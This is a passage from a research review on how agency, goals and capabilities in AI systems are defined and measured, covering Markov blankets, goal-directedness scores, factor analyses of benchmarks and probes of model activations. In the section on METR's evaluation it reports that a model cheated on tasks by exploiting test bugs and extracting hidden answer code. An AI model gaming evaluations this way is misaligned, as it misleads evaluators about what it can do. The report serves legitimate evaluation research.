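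Kenton and colleagues model learning programs that combine an actor and a critic as two agents. In their model, the actor's goal is high ratings and the critic's goal is accurate ratings, so neither aims to maximise the reward. A coarser model has only one agent, which does maximise the reward. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, for a simple one-step case, that the one-agent model is a valid abstraction of the two-agent model. Observers who count one agent and observers who count two can therefore both be right, and they can check that they are.

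This is much weaker than the rule for velocities. It translates detailed models into coarse ones, but a coarse model generally doesn't contain enough information to recover the detailed one. It also doesn't determine what counts as acting rationally. Jørgensen and colleagues show that a group can fail to be a collective agent under one standard of rationality and still qualify under another.

#### Ranking frames by prediction

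Abel and colleagues suggest that observers might choose between frames by how well each frame predicts or explains, which would extend Dennett's intentional stance. A simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues shows how this could work. In it, 1,000 citizens across five countries voted on how much their country should pollute. The researchers then changed the citizens' preferences and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as a single agent with its own utility function.

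The baseline was a prediction that pollution would stay the same. Treating countries as agents cut the error by 95%, from 1.254 to 0.062, when the countries used the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which charges voters for the costs their votes impose on others. It cut the error by 89% when the countries chose the median vote, but made predictions 9% worse when a randomly chosen citizen decided. The observers used the same kind of description each time, so the voting rule made the difference. The simulation is only an illustration, though, and its countries had utility functions of the same mathematical form as their citizens'.

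Prediction can therefore rule out bad frames, but more than one may remain. Dennett allowed that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict a person equally well, and different pairs of planner and reward can predict exactly the same behaviour. Observers also have to agree on what to predict and how much calculation they can do. For example, the claim that a gas wants to shrink does not help a physicist predict the position of every molecule.

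#### Verdicts that survive a change of frame

Some results don't depend on where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment. In Jiang's examples, the value of an action in a given situation depends on the boundary, but the average reward that a fixed policy earns does not, because anyone can run the program and add up the rewards. Jiang also proves performance guarantees for a learning algorithm using only assumptions that hold or fail regardless of the boundary.

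Jørgensen and colleagues similarly prove that grouping a system's parts together can't produce an agent whose behaviour adapts if the parts follow fixed rules that never respond to changes in how the rest of the world works. For example, describing a hundred ordinary thermostats as a heating network doesn't make them an adaptive agent. The proof assumes that the coarse model, which represents the grouped parts, keeps every difference in what they sense and that each coarse intervention corresponds to a detailed one.

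This is probably the most promising reply to Abel and colleagues, because observers need to agree only on a range of acceptable frames, not on the best one. But the theorem covers only one range of frames and one way of failing to be an agent. Nobody has a comparable proof that a mouse is an agent in every reasonable frame, and such a proof would first require a definition of "reasonable".

### Looking for boundaries without an observer

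If the world already contained boundaries, the observer would have one choice fewer to make. Many researchers have hoped to find them using Markov blankets. A Markov blanket is a set of variables b that screens off what is inside a system, x, from what is outside it, y. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) gives the condition as

p(x, y | b) = p(x | b) p(y | b)

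which means that, for someone who already knows b, learning x gives no further information about y. Suppose that an open window cools a room, and that a thermostat closes its contact when its sensor reads below 20 degrees. If we know the exact reading, learning that the contact is closed tells us nothing more about the window. The sensor screens the contact off from the window.

Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets as a tool for statistical inference. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues later used them to mark where self-organising systems end and their surroundings begin, as part of the free-energy principle, a mathematical account of how such systems persist. *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2021) objects that this confuses a scientist's model with the system it describes. The paper distinguishes "Pearl blankets", which belong to the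 model and show which of its variables are independent, from "Friston blankets", which are supposed to be physical boundaries, such as the edge of an organism. The success of Pearl blankets in statistics is no evidence that Friston blankets exist.

If the observer rounds the thermostat's sensor reading to the nearest degree, "20" covers everything from 19.5 to 20.5. An observer who reads "20" and learns that the contact is closed can then infer that the room is below 20, which makes an open window more likely. The rounded reading no longer screens the contact off from the window, although nothing in the room has changed.

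Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that anyone who wants real boundaries faces a dilemma. They can keep the original concept, which is harmless but doesn't settle questions about what exists, or they can add assumptions about how models relate to the world. In the second case, the argument for real boundaries depends mostly on those assumptions rather than on the mathematics.

In reply, *The empire strikes back* (2021) argues that the two kinds of blanket are one concept in two mathematical settings, static inference and systems that change randomly over time. Even if this is right, it doesn't tell us which variables to use. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, welcome the distinction but see a continuum between the two interpretations. Another commentary, *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022),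 puts the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", because a creature has to represent its own boundary to work out what its actions cause. A later paper, *A framework for the use of generative modelling in non-equilibrium statistical mechanics* (2024), sounds similar. It applies the free-energy principle to anything one can draw a boundary around, and holds that the resulting model exists only in relation to an observer.

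In his early work, Friston assumed that a Markov blanket arises when the inside and outside of a system have no direct physical connection. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* points out that this idea came from networks without loops, and questions whether it holds in systems far from equilibrium. These include living things, the cases that matter most.

*Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (2025) describes an attempt to find Markov blankets by sorting a system's microscopic variables into internal, boundary and external ones. Two objects count as equivalent if swapping their insides would not change how their boundaries behave. This could be a useful way to find objects, but it may not distinguish agents from other objects, because a rock may have as good a boundary as a mouse.

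Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, tries to identify objects without using blankets. Biehl thinks one problem with blankets is that they pick out an object at one moment but don't determine which object at the next moment is the same one. In the Game of Life, for example, two moving shapes may collide and leave one behind, and it is unclear which of them survived. Biehl therefore looks for patterns spread over space and time in which every part makes every other part more probable. If two cells are each on half the time but always match, seeing one on raises the probability that the other is on from 1/2 to 1. Biehl scores a pattern using the division whose parts raise each other's probability least, so a loosely connected part lowers the score of the whole pattern.

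With this method, an observer doesn't have to draw the boundary, but someone still has to supply the basic variables and the probabilities. Biehl applied it only to very small systems, because the calculation is unfeasible for large ones without major approximations. Biehl also points out that the method picks out soap bubbles, so this kind of unity isn't enough to make something an agent. The thesis also defines action and perception, but not goals.

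## What a capability is and how many there are

Capabilities are hard to measure because performance also depends on goals. Capability may look like the firmest of the three categories, since we can't see a mouse's goal but can put the mouse in ten mazes and count how often it reaches the cheese. But if the mouse stays where it is, the count doesn't show whether it is unable to find the cheese or has just eaten.

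### Succeeding when it tries

Philosophers have often said that being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, apply this idea to AI systems such as language models. On their account, a model can do a task if there are some conditions in which it reliably succeeds whenever it tries. These conditions include the wording of the prompt and the procedure for picking each word of the output.

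Each part of the definition solves a problem. Harding and Sharadin illustrate these problems with an imaginary man called Kevin, who sorts Ming vases from forgeries. If Kevin gets one vase right, he may be lucky, so he has to succeed reliably. If he gets vases wrong in a dark room, he may still have the ability, so it is enough that he succeeds in some suitable conditions. And if he sorts every vase correctly, he may only be separating shabby vases from well-kept ones, when all the forgeries happen to be shabby. He would then succeed reliably without being able to detect forgeries.

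Models can also get right answers in irrelevant ways. BERT, an early language model, did well on tests of whether one statement follows from another. Researchers found in 2019 that much of its success could be explained by three crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shares enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples they wrote for which these rules gave wrong answers. Another team found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect.

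Harding and Sharadin count a model's output as an attempt at a task if the best explanation of the output is that it was directed at the task. They suggest a behavioural test. If a model is trying to add 23 and 34, changing 23 to 24 should change its answer, but asking for "the sum of 23 and 34" instead of "23 + 34" should not. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question gets 23 + 34 right but fails this test, because it still answers 57 when the numbers change. Evaluators would discard its answers and judge the ability to add only on outputs that pass.

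This brings goals back into the definition of capability. Harding and Sharadin compare their condition to Dennett's view of belief and desire, and they concede that behaviour alone can't determine the best explanation. If many pairs of goal and competence fit the same behaviour, so do many accounts of what a system can do. Suppose a model's sums are always one too high. Its answers depend on the numbers and not on the wording, so by this test it is trying to add and can't. But it might be adding correctly and then adding one. The test can also miss a real inability. A model that is bad at arithmetic and gives a different wrong answer whenever the wording changes would fail the test, and evaluators would discard its mistakes as though it hadn't been trying. Harding and Sharadin think some cases may require looking inside the model.

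### How much of its capability a model uses

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate effort from skill by experiment. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and they measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance with full use of capabilities − random performance)

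Suppose a model has to build tall towers. Random choices would give an average height of 15 cm, the model's skills should allow 17 cm, and its towers average 16.5 cm. The model achieves 1.5 cm of the 2 cm improvement its skills should allow over random choices, so its goal-directedness score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A clumsy model can still score 1 if it does the best its skills allow. Everitt and colleagues complain that earlier measures, including maximum entropy goal-directedness, don't account for such differences in skill.

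The hard part is to find out what a model would achieve if it fully used its capabilities. Everitt and colleagues did this by splitting tasks into subtasks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible two-block tower from three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure each block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In a separate test, the researchers recorded the same model's errors when it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated 10,000 times which two blocks a model with those errors would choose.

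Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, while 20% of its actions went wrong at random and excerpts from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. A final task added measuring to all of this. Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, running each task and subtask 30 times.

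Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. GPT-4 and GPT-4o could build a specified pair of towers almost perfectly, but did no better than the other models when they also had to plan the towers, which lowered their scores. The two most goal-directed models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, used their capabilities so nearly in full that the remaining gap could be due to chance.

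The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. Everitt and colleagues found a similar order when they measured how persistently models rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they remained well below the level its skills allowed. The longer text of the larger tasks did not explain the drop in performance either.

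These results depend on how hard the models try at the subtasks. A model that always measured once would make the same errors in both settings and would score 1, which means full goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues assume that small tasks require less goal-directedness than large ones. They argue that their results support this, because otherwise the models would have scored 1 or the length of the text would have explained the difference. But the results support only the claim that models use more of their skill on small tasks than on large ones. The models might still not use all of it on small tasks, so it is safest to treat the score as a comparison between two settings.

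Whether the missing measurements show a lack of effort is also debatable. Everitt and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that they nearly always had the right idea of how to approach a task, though some needed a nudge to look beyond their first plan. But sticking to a plan through a long job may itself be a skill, and Gemini 1.5 Pro may have lacked it. The models may also have had other goals, since developers often train models to keep answers short and finish promptly. Everitt and colleagues compare this to an animal that saves energy while it looks for food. A model that stops measuring early could be pursuing the goal in its prompt half-heartedly, or two goals at once.

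### One model, several scores

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, ran into the problem of trying when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same basic set-up. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one scores these attempts:

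| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

Counting these attempts as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the tasks as intended. Counting them as successes assumes that getting the expected answer is as good as solving the problem. Leaving them out follows Harding and Sharadin's advice to ignore outputs that weren't directed at the task, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. That is why the interval runs from 13 hours to more than five years of full-time work. Harding and Sharadin warn that the evidence gets weaker as evaluators reject more outputs.

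METR considers none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI, and on the long-term trend, to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It also thinks the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat. A different prompt might therefore have given a different time horizon for the same model.

A model's scores can also differ when nobody disputes that it is trying. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games without instructions, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two top scores for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%. Each score came from a different harness, the software that connects a model to the games. In the standard harness, which ARC Prize uses for every company's models, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses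 to keep. The other harness preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations.

The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. With the standard harness, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on its reasoning setting. With the other harness, it never scored below 96.7%, even with reasoning set to "none". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect when the company turned on the same two features for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* cites the 99.9% as evidence that the new model saturates the benchmark. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many people then compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison itself. With the standard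 harness for both models, the improvement was from 7.8% to 62.7%.

Harding and Sharadin's definition requires only one suitable set of conditions, so 99.9% is the better guide to what Astra can do. Losing its earlier reasoning severely handicaps Astra, as it would a mouse that forgot the maze at every junction and had to rely on scratches it had left on the walls. But Harding and Sharadin also say that complex scaffolding can turn a model into a new one, and that the line between a model and its conditions is largely a matter of convention. A company that wants to compare models needs to use the same harness for all of them, while a customer who will use Astra with its own harness needs the score from that harness. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. It also tested Astra in a harness that let the model write and run code. It attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because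 its human players didn't even have a scratch pad.

### Why scores on different tests go together

Even an undisputed score covers only one test. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it did on a particular benchmark. Speaking of "mathematical ability" means treating results on many tests as signs of a single thing. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about when this is justified.

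In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He explained this "positive manifold" by general intelligence, or *g*. In modern terms, *g* is a latent factor, an unobserved variable that researchers introduce to explain why scores on different tests are correlated. The simplest factor model is

score = loading × factor + remainder

where the loading is the strength of the factor's influence on a test, and the remainder covers everything peculiar to that test, including luck. The scores and the factor all have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and the remainders are unrelated to the factor and to each other.

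Suppose that arithmetic has a loading of 0.8, vocabulary 0.7 and puzzles 0.6. Any two tests have only the factor in common, so their correlation is the product of their loadings. This gives 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for arithmetic and vocabulary, 0.48 for arithmetic and puzzles, and 0.42 for vocabulary and puzzles. Three tests hardly test the model, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. With a fourth test, the model can fail. If the fourth test has a loading of 0.5, its correlations with the other three must be 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30. If we split the four tests into two pairs and multiply the two pairs' correlations, the product must then be the same for every split: 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168.

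Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews the case for *g* in people. A single component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variance in scores on a set of mental tests. Researchers who built separate sets of tests got versions of *g* that correlated above 0.95, and *g* helps to predict education, job performance and health. There is also some evidence for *g* in mice. Krakauer distinguishes the psychometric *g*, a statistical summary of the correlations between tests, from a psychological *g*, a single thing in the mind that causes them. Nearly everyone accepts the psychometric *g*, but researchers disagree about what causes the correlations.

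#### The same correlations without a general ability

Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that the correlations between test scores could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent elements, and a test score is the sum of the elements the test uses. If arithmetic uses a random 64% of them and vocabulary a random 49%, the two tests share about 0.64 × 0.49 × 1,000 = 314 elements. Their correlation is the number of shared elements divided by the square root of 640 × 490, or 314 / 560 ≈ 0.56.

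| Pair of tests | With one general factor | Shared elements | With shared elements only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and vocabulary | 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 | 314 | 314 / 560 = 0.56 |
| Arithmetic and puzzles | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 230 | 230 / 480 = 0.48 |
| Vocabulary and puzzles | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 176 | 176 / 420 = 0.42 |

The two models agree because 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 are the square roots of 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. Adding more tests wouldn't distinguish the models, because the expected correlations in Thomson's model are always products of such square roots. Someone who looked only at the correlations would therefore find one strong factor even in a mind made of 1,000 unrelated parts.

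Van der Maas and colleagues (2006) suggest another explanation, mutualism, in which abilities begin separately and help each other develop. For example, reading builds vocabulary, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In a simple version, each person's final reading level is a starting potential plus 0.3 times their final vocabulary, and their final vocabulary is another starting potential plus 0.3 times their final reading level. Solving the two equations gives a correlation of 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²) = 0.55 between reading and vocabulary, even though the two potentials are unrelated and no general ability exists at the start.

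The explanations differ in what should happen when one part of the system changes. If there is a general ability, raising it should improve scores on every test at once. In Thomson's model, strengthening one element should improve scores only on the tests that use it. Under mutualism, helping a child with reading should also improve the child's vocabulary, but only later.

Factor analysis finds only how individuals differ, which further limits what it can show about how a mind works. If every mouse in a laboratory had an equally good sense of smell, smell would never appear as a factor in their maze scores, even though no mouse could find the cheese without it.

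### How many factors language models have

Language models seem like convenient subjects for this method, since researchers can give them dozens of tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they called comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Training models to follow instructions was associated with better reasoning but worse language modelling, which is some reason to think the factors were distinct. Burnell and colleagues warned that the result depends on the choice of tasks. Ilić and Gignac (2024) studied 591 models on 12 tests and found a strong general factor, with an average correlation of 0.73 between tests. They interpreted this factor as achievement, closer to accumulated knowledge than to intelligence.

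Later studies disagree on the number. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor that accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues (2026) found eight factors in 60 models and 44 benchmarks. Part of the disagreement comes from the rules for keeping factors. Maimon and colleagues used a threshold for the total variance explained and Kaiser's rule, which keeps any factor that explains more variance than the average test contributes. A stricter rule, parallel analysis, keeps a factor only if it explains more variance than expected from a table of random numbers of the same size.

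Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied both rules to a public leaderboard of leading models, using data from 6 July 2026. The main analysis covered 12 benchmarks and 96 configurations, each one model at one reasoning setting. Both rules kept a single factor. So the rules alone can't explain why the studies disagree, and the choice of tests and models probably matters too.

#### Bigger and newer models

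Vocabulary correlates with shoe size among children of different ages because both increase as children grow. Language models may show a general factor for a similar reason. Psychologists usually compare people of about the same age, but a sample of models includes old ones that are bad at nearly everything and new ones that are good at nearly everything. Companies also train their models on much of the same text and try to do well on the same well-known benchmarks.

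Kearns argues that the general factor in language models is largely a proxy for their size. Zhu reports that removing the expected effect of size lowered the average correlation between Kearns's tests from 0.64 to 0.48, so size explains only part of the correlation. Companies no longer publish the size of most leading models, so Zhu used their release dates instead, which accounted for about half the variation in the first factor.

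Zhu then removed the effect of release date from every benchmark. To see any change in the first factor's share of the common variance, Zhu had to extract three factors, more than either rule recommends. The share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the 95% interval for the drop ran from −5.3 to 32.7 percentage points, so it may not have fallen at all. Removing the effect of date also removes real progress, as Zhu acknowledges. A model released a year later may well be better at everything because its developers improved something general.

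#### Whether the structure lasts

If a factor is a real capability, it should persist in new kinds of model. Krakauer looked at 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. Among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, one component accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks. From September 2024, when companies began to release models that reason at length before answering, it accounted for only 64%. Krakauer suggests that general ability was splitting into two abilities, one for searching deeply for an answer and one for recalling a broad range of facts.

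The later figure comes from only four models, and Krakauer accepts that this can't confirm a second factor. With four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would on average give a first component that accounts for more than half the variance, so 64% is hardly distinguishable from noise. Correlations also tend to fall when the models in a sample are about equally good or all score close to full marks. Zhu's much larger sample from July 2026 still shows one dominant factor, with every pair of benchmarks positively correlated, though it uses different benchmarks.

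#### Predicting a test from the others

A factor should also predict scores on tests that weren't used to find it. Zhu tried this with four "economic" benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work or tasks that require a series of actions. Zhu held out each one in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, and three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance, and it barely changed when Zhu removed duplicate settings of the same model.

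Two ways of counting capabilities give different answers. The standard rules find one factor, but three factors predict better than a single average. Zhu suggests that this happens because a pattern can be too weak to count as a separate factor in a small sample and still improve predictions slightly. The three factors had this advantage with linear methods. The single average predicted better with methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the data less well.

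Zhu's test was fairly easy in one respect, because it predicted each of the four economic benchmarks partly from the other three. A harder test would remove all four from the predictors, as Zhu notes. All the scores also come from one leaderboard on one day, so they don't show whether the same factors would predict the scores of next year's models. Kearns offers separate evidence that better categories help predict scores on unseen tests. Kearns's statistical model treats an AI model's size as one influence on several capabilities, and benchmark scores as imperfect measurements of those capabilities. On benchmarks unlike those used to fit it, it predicted scores more accurately than statistical models that predict them directly from size and general performance.

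### Capability indices, demand scales and lists

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, gives each model a single number. Anson Ho and colleagues (2025) developed the approach behind it, and Zhu reports that they placed 179 models on one scale using 38 benchmarks. Two models that were never tested on the same benchmark can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with them. Researchers can add new models and benchmarks to the scale as old benchmarks become too easy.

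Zhu's results suggest that a single number is a good basis for prediction, since even a plain average explained 77% of the variance in a benchmark it didn't include. But such an index is built with only one dimension, so it can't reveal a second. If next year's models became much better at programming and slightly worse at recalling facts, the index would still give each model one number, which would depend on how many programming benchmarks the index included.

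Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, start from the tasks instead of the correlations. They rate how much of each general capability a task demands, then estimate the level of demand a model can meet. For example, a simple sum might demand little reasoning and no specialist knowledge, while a medical diagnosis might demand a lot of both. Because a task's demands stay the same whichever models attempt it, these scales are in principle better suited to new kinds of model than factor analysis, which gives different factors when the sample of models changes.

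Zhou and colleagues report that the demand ratings predict well whether a model will succeed on individual questions, including questions from new tasks and benchmarks. A useful set of capabilities should support such predictions, but their accuracy doesn't show that each scale corresponds to a separate ability. Zhou and colleagues chose capabilities that are meaningful to people, and hard questions often make several demands at once. A predictor could do well by learning which questions are hard overall, even if the scales divided that difficulty into the wrong components.

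*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) takes its list of capabilities from human psychology. It defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which places broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below *g* and many narrow abilities below those. Each of the ten contributes up to 10 points. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the mathematics score rose from 4 points to 10 and the reasoning score from 0 to 7, but both models scored 0 for storing long-term memories.

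Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that weighting abilities equally treats intelligence as a checklist. A system could earn 9 points for speed yet retain nothing new between sessions, and it is doubtful that we should call it generally intelligent. Reynolds prefers to treat general intelligence as a homeostatic cluster, in Boyd's sense of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. On that view, adding up separate scores misses how the abilities support each other.

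A more basic difficulty is that psychologists arrived at these ten abilities by studying how people differ. Human memory and mathematical skill develop in the same brain over the same childhood, and hardly anyone masters advanced mathematics without being able to form new memories. GPT-5's scores show that a machine can combine abilities in ways that people rarely do. The list can still describe what a machine lacks compared with a person, but a single human ability may correspond to several separate abilities in machines, or two human abilities to one.

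Such uneven scores are compatible with studies that find one general factor. If every model scores zero for storing memories, the scores on that test don't vary, so factor analysis can't relate them to scores on other tests. Once some models can store memories and others can't, the new ability may correlate with the existing factor or form a separate one, and we can't determine which from today's scores.

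## Whether goals correspond to anything inside the system

A mouse's behaviour can fit several accounts of its goal equally well, but those accounts may imply different things about its brain. Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent mouse wants nothing and follows a fixed rule. Researchers could rule out indifference if they found a brain state that marked the cheese as the mouse's target, and changing that state made the mouse go after something else. The anti-greedy mouse, which always picks the option it likes least, is harder to rule out. Even if researchers found a circuit that gives each route a number and selects the route with the highest one, they would still have to decide whether the numbers measured liking or disliking. Most people would say liking, but the circuit works the same way under either interpretation.

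Internal evidence for a goal comes in three strengths:

- An observer can decode the goal, which means reading it off the system's internal state.
- Changing that state changes what the system pursues.
- The same change has the same effect in many situations, including new ones.

A thermostat's dial provides all three: it shows the target temperature, turning it changes that target, and it works as well in one house as in another. A car's speedometer allows only decoding, because it shows how fast the car is going but pushing the needle doesn't slow the car down.

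If an observer decodes the location of cheese from a mouse's brain activity, that is evidence about what the mouse knows, but only indirect evidence about what it wants. A mouse that feared cheese would need to know where it was, just as a mouse that wanted it would.

### Classifiers for goal-directedness

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained classifiers to recognise goal-directed systems from example policies. Some policies chose actions at random, some were near-optimal for a reward function with random values everywhere, and some were near-optimal for a "sparse" reward function, with random values in only a few places. A policy's goal-directedness score is p / (1 − p), where p is a classifier's estimated probability that the policy came from one of the reward-based methods rather than the random one. A probability of 0.9 gives a score of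 9.

In decision problems with ten states and four actions, the most useful clue for the classifiers was how often a policy stayed in the same state. Policies computed from rewards stayed put less often and kept more states within reach. The classifiers could not reliably distinguish sparse rewards from dense ones in these problems.

Xu and Rivera then tested whether their classifiers had learned to detect goal-directedness in Taxi, a simple game in which a driver collects and delivers a passenger. They changed 70 to 80 actions in each of several policies trained on the game, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. The classifiers rated the scrambled policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Swapping the actions in pairs, so that north became south and east became west, didn't change the ratings either. Xu and Rivera suspect that the classifiers had learned to detect how often a policy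 leaves the taxi where it is, in which case a taxi that always drives the wrong way could still get a good score.

In their last experiment, they trained copies of LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on mathematics problems and examined the copies' internal activity. For some copies, the training scored the model's prediction of every token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, and for others only ten random tokens or one. A classifier trained on the copies' activations (the numbers a network computes as it processes a text) also correctly ranked copies trained on a different set of problems by how many tokens had been scored. This shows that activations carry information about how a model was trained. The result is much weaker evidence about goals, because all the copies learned to continue similar texts, and nobody showed that the copies trained on fewer scored tokens pursued any outcome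 more than the others did.

Rajcic and Søgaard draw the opposite lesson from an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two tasks. Each task was to separate two clouds of random points, and the clouds' centres and spreads differed between the tasks. They then tested whether probes could identify a network's task from its raw weights. Linear and non-linear probes both did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard admit that the probes' limitations could explain this, but they think the deeper reason is that networks don't encode goals directly, since many different sets of weights can do the same job.

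A small example shows why this conclusion is too strong. Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights in turn. One task needs the weights' product to be 6, and another needs it to be −6. Weights of (2, 3) or (−2, −3) solve the first task, and weights of (2, −3) or (−2, 3) solve the second. Neither weight alone reveals which task the network does, and no linear probe can separate the two tasks, but multiplying the weights distinguishes them. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply, though in a larger network it might need far more than 1,000 examples.

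If the two tasks require different classifications, an easier way to tell the networks apart is to run each on a few well-chosen points. Because this works, the information must be in the weights. If one classification suits both tasks, the networks have no relevant difference to find. The experiment therefore shows that a general-purpose probe may fail on raw weights, but it doesn't test activations, which Xu and Rivera used for their language models. Also, a network that sorts points into two groups has a goal only in the sense that its designers trained it for something.

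### A language model in a grid world

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines behavioural tests with probes of GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model whose weights are public. The model was given a text map showing a grid's walls, the model's position and a goal square, and was asked for one move at a time. The 300 grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from completely open to maze-like, and the model attempted each one ten times.

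The model chose a best move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Accuracy also fell from 100% on open grids to 66.6% in the densest mazes. Reflecting, rotating or transposing a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the structure of the task and not to incidental details of the layout.

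The researchers then added objects that might attract the model. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key and reached the goal. When they removed the door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two paths were equally short and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal 71.4% of the time, compared with 75.5% on the same grid without a key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress because it has read about games. That would make the key a second, weaker goal, but picking it up could equally be a habit that interferes with the model's only goal.

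To see whether internal evidence could help, the researchers trained probes to reconstruct the map from the model's activations just before it began to reason. The probes classified each square as containing the model, the goal, a wall or nothing. On 11 by 11 grids, a small neural network classified 75.7% of squares correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The neural network identified the goal square in 83 to 99% of cases but also labelled neighbouring squares as the goal. Its top prediction for the goal was on average less than two steps from the true position, even on the largest grids. After the model had reasoned, the map's overall accuracy fell from about 75% to 60%.

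If the model's internal picture of the grid is blurred, some of its mistakes may be sensible moves according to that picture. Arghal and colleagues found that 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid decoded from the model. They take this as evidence that many failures come from poor information rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The reverse figure, given in their appendix, weakens this argument. On the smallest grids, 86.6% of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real one. Together, the two figures imply that roughly 8.6% of all moves there were right only on the real grid, and 1.3% only on the decoded map. On the largest grids, both shares are about 13%. So the decoded map never predicts the model's moves clearly better than the real grid, as it should if it accurately showed how the model represented the grid. Many of the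 map's errors probably come from the probe. The researchers got better predictions by allowing for several likely positions of the model and the goal, but allowing more positions also makes more moves count as correct.

They also tried to decode the model's plans, using a probe that predicted up to ten future moves at once from a single set of activations. The probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the model reasoned and 66.5% afterward, compared with 25% for random guessing. It predicted all of the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases before the model reasoned, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. However, random guessing is a low standard because paths often continue in a straight line, so a probe that could decode only the next move could do better than chance by repeating it.

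### Changing the goal from inside

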